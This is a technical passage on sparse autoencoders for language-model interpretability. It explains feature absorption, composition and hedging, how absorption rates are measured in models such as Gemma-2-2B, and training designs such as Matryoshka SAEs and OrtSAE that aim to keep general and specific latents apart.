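| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
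| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child latent adds the parent and child features in a fixed ratio, so it can't fully represent a strong parent with an ordinary child. The parent latent activates weakly to supply the rest, or not at all if the parent feature is weak enough. Chanin and colleagues call the weak activation partial absorption. They also found it when the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, with the parent latent's activation at 0.67 on inputs with both features, compared with 1.00 on inputs with the parent alone.

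Auditors often ignore weak activations because they tend to be noisy. With partial absorption, some of those weak activations are real cases of the concept, and a cut-off of 0.3 would discard all the child inputs in the table.

Sometimes the general latent wins instead. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, study when a single shared latent for a family such as fruit is cheaper than separate latents for apple, banana and pear. They also use the word "absorption", but for the opposite outcome, in which the specific concepts collapse into the general direction. Their penalty is a fixed cost $\lambda$ for each active latent. If $k$ specific features are present at once, separate latents cost $\lambda k$. The shared latent costs only $\lambda$, but it leaves out the part of each feature that is not common to the family. If that part has size $\alpha$, the error is $\alpha^2 k$, and the shared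 latent is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $k = 1$, no penalty is large enough to favor the general latent, because both options use one latent and only the specific one reconstructs the input perfectly. Spelling is such a case, since each token is only one word. A sentence that mentions apples, bananas and pears could be different, because one general fruit latent could replace three specific ones.

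### The absorption rate

To find out how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate for each letter and SAE. They compute it as follows:

1. Find the letter's main latents with the splitting test from the previous section. This gives one latent or, if the concept has split, several.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200, use a random sample of 200.
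3. On each of these tokens, estimate how much $m$ would fall if each active latent were set to zero. They use integrated gradients, a faster approximation to ablating the latents one by one.
4. Take the latent with the largest effect. Count the token as absorbed if this latent's cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025 and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the second-largest.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

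Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 tokens that start with S, the main latent does not activate on 150 of them, and 90 of those 150 pass the test in step 4. The absorption rate is 90/1,000, or 9%. An auditor would also count the other 60 tokens as misses, but the rate excludes them because no single latent clearly replaced the main one.

Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting examples. Most of the absorbing latents they detected had a cosine similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. They expect any ablation margin between 0.5 and 3.0 to work as well as 1.0. They chose strict conditions because they mainly wanted to prove that absorption exists in real SAEs. The rate counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive, so it leaves out partial absorption. It also leaves out tokens where several latents share the letter's direction.

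The rate also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. Around layer 18, attention moves the letter information from the word's position to the position where the model will give its answer, so changing a latent at the word's position then has almost no effect on the output. Chanin and colleagues believe that absorption continues in the later layers, where this test can't detect it.

They describe the rate as a conservative estimate, and for these reasons it probably is. But Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated how many of the counted tokens are false positives, so the rate isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound.

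The absorption rate also depends on the threshold that decides where splitting ends. In the earlier example of one latent that covers 70% of a concept's cases and ten that cover 3% each, only the first counts as a main latent, so up to 30% of the cases could count as absorbed. With a threshold of 0.01, all eleven count as main latents and the absorption rate is zero. Chanin and colleagues say that any threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 works well. This holds for the letters they plot, because each extra latent after the real splits adds less than 0.01. But for a concept with a few medium-sized special cases, the same SAE could get very different rates depending on the threshold.

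Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, adapted the measure so that it works at every layer. Chanin and colleagues had already outlined how to do this. Instead of ablating a latent, one can calculate what share of the activation's component along the probe direction comes from that latent:

$$\frac{\hat{a}_l \cdot d_p}{a \cdot d_p}$$

Here $a$ is the model's activation, $d_p$ is the probe direction and $\hat{a}_l$ is the part of the reconstruction that latent $l$ adds. Shares can be summed over latents to include absorption spread across several of them. SAEBench also reports an absorption fraction. *Feature Hedging* (2025) explains that this fraction detects a parent latent that still fires but more weakly than usual. This version covers more cases and takes less compute, but it no longer tests whether the model uses the absorbed direction.

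### How width and sparsity change the rate

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. The rate was higher in SAEs with about 65,000 latents than in those with about 16,000, and higher in SAEs with a lower L0. Shi and colleagues put the highest mean rates at about 35%, meaning that for about 35% of the tokens the probe gets right, the main latents are inactive and a single other latent dominates the spelling. The rate varied widely by letter and showed no clear pattern across the first 18 layers.

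Both trends fit the argument that absorption occurs because it reduces the number of active latents. A wider dictionary has room for more single-word latents, each of which can take over representing the letter for its own word. Stronger sparsity pressure increases the benefit of removing each activation.

Chanin and colleagues also found absorption outside Gemma Scope, in SAEs they trained on the early layers of two other small open models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. For Llama, they tried both ReLU and Top-K SAEs.

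A higher L0 reduces absorption but makes latents less precise. In SAEs with a low L0, the best latent for a letter tended to have high precision and low recall. With a high L0, it tended to catch more of the letter's tokens but also fire on many others. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in later layers, and no SAE matched the probe. The best L0 also varied by letter within a layer. For a rare letter like Z, the lowest L0 gave the best F1, while several other letters did best at 30 to 50. Since an SAE has one L0 for all its concepts, an auditor who chooses it to suit one concept will get worse latents for others.

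Low recall can also make interventions less reliable. In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to change which first letter the model reported. They set the latent for the true letter to zero and gave the latent for a randomly chosen letter its usual activation. On average the best SAEs replaced the letter to a substantial degree, but the edit worked completely on some tokens and not at all on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because setting the "starts with S" latent to zero does nothing on a token where it was already inactive. Chanin and colleagues didn't check how many of the failures had this cause.

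### Dorrell's condition on pairs of latents

The toy models assume perpendicular features of equal strength. The rule from the previous section, that no latent in an optimal dictionary fires only when a particular other latent does, holds without those assumptions. Dorrell derives it from the fact that no small change to an optimal dictionary can lower its loss.

The condition for a pair of latents comes from a change much like the $\delta$ argument. Let $p$ and $c$ be two latents with activations $z_p$ and $z_c$ and decoder directions $w_p$ and $w_c$ of length 1, and suppose that $c$ fires only when $p$ does. On every input, lower $z_p$ by a small amount $\delta z_c$, and add $\delta w_p$ to $c$'s direction. The reconstruction stays the same:

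$$(z_p - \delta z_c)\,w_p + z_c\,(w_c + \delta w_p) = z_p w_p + z_c w_c$$

Let $\bar{z}_c$ be the average activation of $c$ over all inputs and $\theta$ the angle between the two directions. The change lowers the average activation of $p$ by $\delta \bar{z}_c$. It also makes $c$'s direction longer by about $\delta \cos\theta$, and scaling it back to length 1 raises $c$'s average activation by $\delta \bar{z}_c \cos\theta$. The net reduction is $\delta \bar{z}_c (1 - \cos\theta)$. This is positive unless the two directions are identical, so a dictionary with such a pair can't be optimal.

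If $c$ sometimes fires without $p$, the change would push $z_p$ below zero on those inputs, which isn't allowed. Raising $z_p$ on every input and correcting the decoder's offset would fix this, but it adds to the penalty. Let $M$ be the largest activation of $c$ while $p$ is off. The extra cost is $\delta M$, and the pair can survive only if this cancels the saving:

$$\frac{M}{\bar{z}_c} \ge 1 - \cos\theta$$

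For a strict hierarchy, $M$ is zero and the condition fails, which leaves either splitting or absorption. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting with a leftover category, because the general latent keeps only the cases that have no specific latent. By this account, an accurate label for latent 6510 would be "starts with S and has no latent of its own". The cases that label covers depend on the rest of the dictionary, so they can change when someone trains a new SAE on the same model.

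The condition is much weaker for pairs that are only nearly hierarchical. In the toy model, the child has strength 1 on 5% of inputs, so $\bar{z}_c$ is 0.05. With perpendicular directions, the pair meets the condition if the child latent fires at a twentieth of its normal strength on a single input where the parent doesn't fire.

This affects how much we can conclude from Dorrell's test, which found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents in GPT-2 Small. The SAE had 24,576 latents. Dorrell ran it on 65,024 tokens and tested only the 3,700 latents that were active on more than 0.5% of them. He got the same result with a cut-off of 0.2%, which gave 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs. This is convincing evidence that strict hierarchies are absent among the common latents. But as Dorrell acknowledges, a child that fires with its parent on all but one token can still pass the test. Both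 versions also excluded most of the SAE's latents because they fired too rarely. A latent for one word, like latent 1085, would usually fall below the 0.2% cut-off, so the test provides little evidence about the sort of latent that absorbs letters.

The violations on other kinds of text show how relations between latents can change. On French and German text, the parents were latents that respond to foreign words in English, such as "résumé", and the children were ordinary grammar latents. Each parent fired so widely that it fired wherever its child did. On English text, one of these children had fired 626 times, but never with its parent. An auditor who inferred a hierarchy from the French text would have recorded a relation absent from the SAE's training data.

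Absorption also makes real hierarchies harder to find. The usual approach, which *Tree SAE* (2026) calls activation coverage, treats one latent as the parent of another if it fires whenever the other does. The word "short" starts with S, but latent 6510 doesn't fire on it, so this method would not link latent 6510 to latent 1085. The method also makes false links, because a latent that fires on nearly everything covers many unrelated latents. Zhang and colleagues organise states into a lattice by the inputs they share, and point out that the lattice reflects the learned activation regions and need not follow human meanings. An auditor looking for all the latents that carry "starts with S" therefore has to look beyond the ones that fire alongside the main latent.

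### Is the probe a fair standard?

Shi and colleagues raise the more basic concern that the absorption rate compares latents with a probe's direction and not with the model's own units. A probe trained to recognise S words will find a direction that separates them whether or not the model represents "starts with S" as a single feature. The model may instead store the first letter of "short" as a fact about that word, in which case latent 1085 would describe the model accurately and there would be no general feature for it to absorb.

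The second ablation is good evidence that the model stores the first letter of "short" in a direction it shares with other S words. The effect on spelling disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed only the component along the probe's direction, which the probe had learned from many S words. Removing this shared direction should have made less difference if the model had stored the letter in a way specific to "short".

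The absorption rate doesn't repeat this step for each token. It requires only a large ablation effect, which could come from removing the identity of the word, and a cosine similarity above 0.025. About one in nine random directions would pass that threshold in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space. Typical absorbing latents score well above it, so most of the counted cases may be real, but the published rates are weaker evidence than the case study. Applying the second ablation to a random sample of the counted tokens would help estimate how many are false positives.

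How much this matters depends on the claim. Someone who claims that SAEs distort the model's own features needs to know what those features are, and the absorption rate can't establish that. An auditor who uses latent 6510 to find words that start with S doesn't need to know them. She chose the concept herself, and the latent misses "short" however the model stores the letter.

For concepts without a probe, the SAE's own weights might help detect absorption. In the $\delta$ argument, each latent's encoder and decoder directions are identical without absorption and 45 degrees apart with full absorption. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for such mismatches, perhaps also to work out which concepts are parents of which, but they caution that the two directions can differ for other reasons.

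## How one latent comes to carry several concepts

Latent 1085 carries two concepts, the word "short" and its first letter. Absorption produced this mixture, which was possible because every "short" starts with S. Latents can also mix concepts when neither implies the other. In composition, a large dictionary has a latent for a combination of concepts, such as "blue square". In hedging, a dictionary with too few latents, or too few active at once, adds part of one concept to the latent for another.

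### Composition

Leask and colleagues illustrate composition with a network that represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and two of them fire on every input. A larger SAE might have nine latents, one for each combination, and only one fires at a time. If the six directions are perpendicular and every feature has strength 1, the two dictionaries compare as follows:

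| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents per input | 2 | 1 |
| Total activation per input | 2 | 1.41 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error if only one latent may fire | 1 | 0 |

The nine-latent dictionary is sparser by either measure, for the same reason as with "dog" and "start of sentence" earlier. Every input has one colour and one shape, so this dictionary uses 0.59 fewer units of activation on every input, whether or not colour and shape are correlated. A "blue square" latent is therefore no evidence that the network treats blue squares as a special kind of thing.

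Dictionary size is the main limit on composition. Four attributes with ten values each need 40 latents if each value gets its own, but 10,000 if each combination does. If the dictionary has only a few spare latents, using them for the most common combinations lowers the loss most, so correlation does matter here. Variation in the concepts' strengths also limits composition, as in partial absorption. On a square with half the usual blue, a "blue square" latent leaves a squared error of 0.125, while separate latents leave none.

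Composition looks just like splitting to an auditor searching for "blue". She finds three latents, each with a precision of 1 and, if the shapes are equally common, a recall of one third.

Composition is harder to demonstrate than to describe, because someone has to decide which features are basic. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the idea on artificial data with two hidden dimensions. In a reply below their post, one of them agreed with a commenter that the true features of the first dataset weren't the ones they had claimed. The SAE therefore wasn't really learning composed features there.

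### Taking latents apart with a meta-SAE

Leask and colleagues had noticed during their stitching experiments that some latents in larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one. To look for such combinations throughout a dictionary, they trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE. If $w_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the meta-SAE approximates it as

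$$w_i \approx \sum_j a_{ij} m_j + b$$

where the $m_j$ are the directions of the meta-latents, most of the coefficients $a_{ij}$ are zero, and $b$ is an offset.

They trained the meta-SAE on the 49,152 directions of one of their GPT-2 Small SAEs. It had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active per direction. Each meta-latent therefore helps to rebuild about 85 directions on average, so it has to represent something that many latents share. Because the training set was so small, they ran through it 2,000 times.

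These are three of the decompositions:

| Latent | Meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists and their work; famous people; German; astronomy and space; electricity; an initial capital E |
| Rugby | Playing sports; sports leagues; Ireland; an initial R |
| Android operating system | Mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

To test whether such lists are informative, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own description from five. The other four described random latents. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, against 20% by chance, which shows that the meta-latents' descriptions are usually related to the latent's own. But random alternatives make the test fairly easy, since "science, German, famous people" fits Einstein much better than it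 fits a latent for "make sure". A stricter test for the Einstein latent would use other scientists as the alternatives.

The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain roughly 5% of a random vector in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, so the decoder directions share a lot of structure. But the unexplained part of a decoder direction is still typically about two thirds as long as the direction itself.

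Some of that leftover could be further shared parts that did not fit within four meta-latents. Some could also be specific to one latent, in which case the list of parts omits what makes that latent worth having. The parts listed for Einstein fit Manfred Eigen, a German Nobel laureate in chemistry, almost as well, so the difference between the two men must lie in the amounts of each part or in the leftover. It is therefore safer to describe the Einstein latent as "a combination that includes scientist, German and famous person" than as "scientist plus German plus famous person".

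Latents can also share structure for reasons other than composition. If a dictionary has separate latents for forty breeds of dog, their directions may all be close to a common "dog" direction, and a meta-SAE can save space by learning that direction once. This would happen even if the network had a genuine feature for each breed.

Leask and colleagues have better evidence that the parts aren't just a product of compressing a list of directions. Many meta-latents closely matched latents in a smaller, ordinary SAE, which had 3,072 latents and was trained on the network's activations. When the team replaced the meta-latents' directions with their closest matches from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse.

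None of this shows that GPT-2 uses the parts when it processes "Einstein". The variance figure concerns directions, the matching test concerns descriptions, and neither involves changing the model's activations. On Shi and colleagues' scale of claims, a claim about use needs an intervention, such as removing the "German" component from the Einstein latent's contribution and checking whether the model gets worse at predicting Einstein's country of birth but not his profession. The Einstein latent would be useful in either case, since an auditor often wants a single accurate name for a person.

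Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, grants that point about Einstein but tries to make latents harder to take apart. He trains a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and adds a penalty for each latent,

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert w_i - \hat{w}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\hat{w}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of $w_i$ and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. The penalty is close to 1 for a latent that the meta-SAE rebuilds easily and close to 0 for one that it can't.

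On GPT-2 Large, the best penalty setting lowered the average correlation between latents' firings by 7.5% but raised the reconstruction error by 9.3%. A stronger penalty made both worse. Levinson also tested how well a language model could use each latent's description to tell real examples from altered ones, scoring it from −1 to 1. The mean score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, and the score was higher in 51.6% of matched pairs of latents.

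In one of his examples, an ordinary latent fired on both senses of "too" ("too hot" and "me too"), while the penalised SAE had a separate latent for each. The ordinary latent fires when either sense is present, whereas a composed latent such as "Einstein" fires only when its parts occur together. Separating the senses didn't improve the descriptions either. The original latent scored 0.727, and the two new ones scored 0.681 and 0.174.

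### Hedging in a dictionary that is too narrow

Hedging happens when an SAE has too few latents, unlike composition, which requires spare ones. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with a single latent on data with two features. One dataset had the same frequencies as the first toy model of absorption: 20% of inputs contained only the parent, 5% contained both parent and child, and the rest contained neither. We can call the parent "dog" and the child "Labrador".

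The SAE can't represent both features properly with one latent. One might expect it to represent "dog" and ignore "Labrador", but a mixture has a lower reconstruction error. Suppose the latent's direction has length 1 and lies at an angle $\theta$ from "dog" towards "Labrador", and that encoder and decoder use the same direction without offsets. With $p_{10}$ as the share of inputs with only the parent and $p_{11}$ as the share with both, the average squared error is

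$$p_{10}\sin^2\theta + p_{11}(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The first term is the cost of adding some "Labrador" to other dogs. The second is the error on Labradors, which falls as the direction turns towards them. The total is lowest when

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2p_{11}}{p_{10}}$$

For these frequencies the best angle is about 13 degrees, and the error falls from 0.050 for a pure "dog" latent to 0.038. The direction then contains 0.24 times as much "Labrador" as "dog", close to the ratio of about a quarter in both the encoder and the decoder of the trained SAE.

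The resulting latent still fires on every dog and on nothing else, so the label "dog" has perfect precision and recall. But on a poodle, the latent adds 0.22 units of "Labrador" to the reconstruction. Someone who used it to steer the model towards dogs would also steer it slightly towards Labradors.

Hedging doesn't require a hierarchy. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso varied how often the second feature occurred with and without the first:

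| Relation | Second feature when the first is present | Second feature when the first is absent | What the single latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | The first feature alone |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | The first plus some of the second |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | The first plus some of the second, but only with a low sparsity penalty |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | The first minus some of the second |

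A high sparsity penalty helps in the positively correlated case because a mixed latent would also fire when the second feature occurs alone, which adds to the penalty. The penalty doesn't prevent mixing in the hierarchical case, where the second feature never occurs alone, or mixtures that subtract a feature, since subtraction never causes extra firing. An SAE with two latents recovered both features perfectly in the two correlated cases.

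One test for hedging in language models adds 64 latents to a trained SAE and continues training, alongside a copy that gets no new latents. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose the components that now have latents of their own. The hedging degree is the average size of the difference between the two versions' old latents along the new latents' directions, minus the same average along 64 random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, it fell as SAE width increased. It was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested.

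One case study added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent fired on CSS scripts in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages often use to link to CSS files. The "rel" latent had apparently included part of the CSS concept because "rel" and CSS usually occur together. The hedging degree can't show that the network itself keeps the two concepts separate, though, because a general latent would also shift if one of its special cases got its own latent.

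### Hedging when too few latents can fire

An SAE with a latent for every feature can still mix features if L0 is too low. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives an example with two features, A and B. A occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. The SAE has two latents, but only one can fire on each input.

With one latent for A and one for B, the SAE reconstructs A perfectly when it occurs alone but misses one feature when both are present, so the average squared error is 0.4. If the first latent instead combines A and B in a 3:2 ratio, the error is 0.31 on inputs with A alone and 0.08 on inputs with both, and the average falls to 0.154.

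This proves that the clean dictionary isn't optimal, but the mixed one isn't either. The example keeps the second latent fixed at B, but if that latent instead represents "A and B" while the first represents A, the error is zero. This solution is absorption, because B never occurs without A here. A low L0 can therefore cause absorption as well as hedging.

A larger toy model had 50 features, with an average of 11 present at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, while with an L0 of 18, only some latents were wrong. Raising the L0 from 2 to 11 during training left many latents wrong, but lowering it from 20 to 11 worked.

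At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, and an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and here they would have chosen the trained SAE over the correct one.

As with a narrow dictionary, each latent mixed in a positive amount of features positively correlated with its own and a negative amount of those negatively correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that a latent for French poetry could contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together. This pattern doesn't quite follow from their general proof, which covers an SAE without offsets. In that case, a latent for one feature mixes in a positive amount of any other feature that occurs with it, even if the two are independent or negatively correlated. The trained SAEs mixed in nothing when the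 features were uncorrelated. This may be because they had offsets, and subtracting the average activation can leave only the correlations.

Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the decoder. They average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions become more similar, which raises the average. In the toy model, the average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes that used a few latents also performed best at an L0 of around 200. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

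The measure is presented as one signal among several, since its curve can be nearly flat over a wide range above the correct L0. A single L0 also may not suit every latent. Some latents in Gemma-2-2B seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed.

The first-letter results in the previous section point to a much lower L0, between 25 and 100 depending on the layer. The two results come from different SAEs and tasks, and the tests also used the latents differently. The first-letter test scored the single best latent, while the probes at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B combined 16 latents and could compensate for splits and false positives. An auditor who relies on one latent per concept may therefore need a sparser SAE than an auditor who combines several.

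The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 fell to about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. The latents were cleanest at that L0 but still contained some of the features that had no latent, so choosing the right L0 doesn't eliminate hedging caused by a narrow dictionary.

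### Telling the three mixtures apart

| | Absorption | Composition | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the concepts | One implies the other | Any, if they occur together | Usually correlated, positively or negatively |
| When the latent fires | The specific latent fires on its own cases, and the general one is silent or weak there | When all the parts are present | On the main concept, and sometimes on a correlated one |
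| What its decoder adds | The specific latent adds the general concept too | All the parts, in a fixed ratio | The main concept plus or minus some of another |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | More absorption | More composition | Less hedging |
| Misleading label | "Starts with S" for a latent that misses "short" | "Blue" for a latent that fires only on blue squares | "Dog", if the reader assumes that the latent adds nothing else |

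Counting firings can reveal the problem with the first two labels, because both latents have low recall or miss particular cases. It can't reveal the problem with the third when the concepts form a hierarchy, so the auditor has to examine the decoder, for example by comparing its direction with a probe for the correlated concept. A match could indicate either hedging or absorption, since an absorbing latent also contains a second concept. According to *Feature Hedging*, the encoder helps to distinguish them, because absorption creates a mismatch between encoder and decoder and hedging doesn't.

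Making the dictionary wider trades hedging for absorption and composition.

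## Training dictionaries that keep general and specific concepts apart

Since no dictionary size avoids all three mixtures, several research groups have changed the training objective. The main designs either reward latents that stay general or penalise latents that resemble each other. Some newer designs build parent and child latents into the SAE.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries nested inside one another like Russian dolls. In their main SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the smallest dictionary consists of the first 2,048 latents, the next of the first 6,144, and so on through 14,336 and 30,720 to all 65,536. Each dictionary has to rebuild the activation without the latents that come after it. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes and $w_i$ the decoder direction of latent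 $i$, the loss is

$$L(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, w_i \right\rVert_2^2$$

plus a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, while the last 34,816 contribute only to the largest. A standard SAE is the special case with one size in the list.

The parent and child features from the toy model of absorption show why this helps. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the parent latent and the full one contains both. The full dictionary can reconstruct an input with both features perfectly, with or without absorption. The small dictionary has a squared error of 1 on this input if the parent latent fires, because it misses only the child feature, and 2 if the latent doesn't fire. If the child is present on 5% of inputs, absorption therefore adds 0.05 to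 the average loss. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent, so the nested loss discourages it but doesn't rule it out.

Bussmann and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where each child feature could occur only when its parent did. A standard SAE showed absorption, but in the Matryoshka SAE the parent latents kept firing alongside their children, and the decoder directions closely matched the true features.

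The same difference appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. A standard SAE with 300 latents had a latent that fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a standard SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue and also kept a general latent that fired on both names.

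On Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 for first letters, compared with 0.49 for a batch Top-K SAE of the same size. It needed an average of one latent per letter, while the batch Top-K SAE needed three. Matryoshka training also seems to reduce composition. Among SAEs with 36,864 latents, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka decoder directions and 55% in the standard ones. The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations slightly less well (70% of the variance, compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

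However, the nested loss protects a general latent only from latents that enter at a later level. If a general latent and its special cases are among the last 34,816, they appear in the same term of the loss, and absorption lowers the loss just as it does in a standard SAE. This could easily happen to rare concepts, because training fills the early levels with whatever lowers the average error most. First letters are common, so the low absorption rate may not hold for the rare concepts an auditor is often looking for. Drawing the dictionary sizes at random for each batch would sometimes put almost any two latents at different levels. When Bussmann and colleagues tried this on SAEs with about 16,000 latents, most results were similar and a few were slightly worse.

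### Hedging in the inner dictionaries

The smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE is a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs hedge. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a drawback of the design, citing *Feature Hedging* without measuring hedging in its own experiments. A small extension of the "dog" and "Labrador" calculation suggests that the claim is right.

Suppose there are two nested dictionaries. The small one has only the "dog" latent, at an angle $\theta$ towards "Labrador", and the full one adds a latent for Labradors. With the same simplifications as before, the two errors add up to

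$$2p_{10}\sin^2\theta + p_{11}(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The error on other dogs counts twice, because the extra latent does not fire on them and so cannot correct it. The error on Labradors counts once, because the full dictionary can remove it. The total is lowest when

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{p_{11}}{p_{10}}$$

If 20% of inputs contain only "dog" and 5% contain both "dog" and "Labrador", the best angle is about 7 degrees, compared with 13 degrees for an SAE with only one latent. The "dog" latent therefore contains 0.12 times as much "Labrador" as "dog", even though Labradors have their own latent. With five nested dictionaries, where only the largest has the Labrador latent, the angle rises to about 11 degrees.

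Matryoshka training probably replaces some absorption with hedging. This is a good tradeoff for an auditor who uses latents to find cases, but less good for someone who wants to steer the model.

### Penalising similar decoder directions

Korznikov and colleagues start from a geometric sign that absorption and composition have in common. A "blue square" latent that adds both parts equally has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the "blue" latent, and a "Labrador" latent that has fully absorbed "dog" has the same similarity with the "dog" latent. Their design, OrtSAE, penalises such pairs by adding to the loss a multiple of

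$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\max_{j \neq i}\ \cos(w_i, w_j)\right)^2$$

where $N$ is the dictionary size. Each latent is compared with its nearest neighbour, and squaring makes close pairs count for much more than distant ones.

A full search for nearest neighbours among 65,536 latents would take about two billion comparisons at every training step. OrtSAE instead shuffles the latents into eight groups of 8,192 and searches only within each group. Two similar latents share a group in about one step out of eight, which is often enough over a long training run.

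At an L0 of 70 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the penalty cut the absorption rate by 65%, or 0.17, compared with a batch Top-K SAE. Korznikov and colleagues got a similar pattern at layer 20:

| SAE | Absorption rate | Variance explained in the activations | Variance a meta-SAE explains in the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch Top-K | 0.220 | 0.843 | 0.490 |
| OrtSAE | 0.095 | 0.836 | 0.340 |
| Matryoshka | 0.015 | 0.811 | 0.349 |

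OrtSAE loses less reconstruction accuracy than the Matryoshka SAE but leaves much more absorption. The two have about the same amount of composition, as measured with the meta-SAE.

A latent in the batch Top-K SAE fired only on the word "Queen", but its direction was close to the sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for the word "Queen" and one for royal titles in general. Labeling the batch Top-K latent "Queen" would have accurately described when it fired, but would have left out that it also added the general idea of royalty to the reconstruction.

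The penalty does not distinguish redundant latents from concepts that the network represents in similar directions. Nearby points on a circle, such as Sunday and Monday, are a likely example. Pushing their latents apart could reduce tiling, which Subspace-Aware SAEs avoid by grouping latents, but it could also move the latents away from the directions that the network uses. About 9% of OrtSAE's latents had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with every latent in the batch Top-K SAE, while 1.5% of the batch Top-K SAE's latents had no match in OrtSAE by the same measure. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that OrtSAE finds more distinct features. Some of the unmatched latents may be new concepts, but the penalty could also produce this gap by itself, because it moves directions apart.

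The same caution applies to a common measure of composition, which Bussmann and colleagues calculate by averaging each latent's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour. This measure is sensible for SAEs that weren't trained to optimise it. OrtSAE is trained to minimise nearly the same quantity, so its low score mainly shows that the training penalty was strong enough.

### Comparing activations across a batch

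*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes splitting and absorption to the way the usual sparsity penalties treat each input separately. Suppose a concept is present with strength 1 on 18 inputs in a batch. The activations sum to 18 whether one latent covers all the inputs or two latents cover nine each, so the usual penalty does not favor keeping the concept in one latent.

Their alternative is to treat a latent's activations over the whole batch as one long vector and penalise its length, the square root of the sum of squares. A single latent has a length of $\sqrt{18}$, or 4.2, while two latents with nine inputs each have lengths of 3 and 3, which add up to 6. This is an instance of the Minkowski inequality. For any two vectors $a$ and $b$,

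$$\lVert a + b \rVert \le \lVert a \rVert + \lVert b \rVert$$

and the two sides are equal only if the vectors point the same way. Latents that fire on different inputs have activation vectors at right angles, so dividing a concept between them always increases the total length.

Absorption is less simple because the child feature needs a latent in any case. Take 100 inputs with the toy model's frequencies, 20 with only the parent and five with both features:

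| | Length of the parent latent | Length of the child latent | Sum of lengths | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 5.00 | 2.24 | 7.24 | 30.0 |
| Full absorption | 4.47 | 3.16 | 7.63 | 27.1 |

Absorption lowers the sum of activations, as before, but it raises the sum of lengths.

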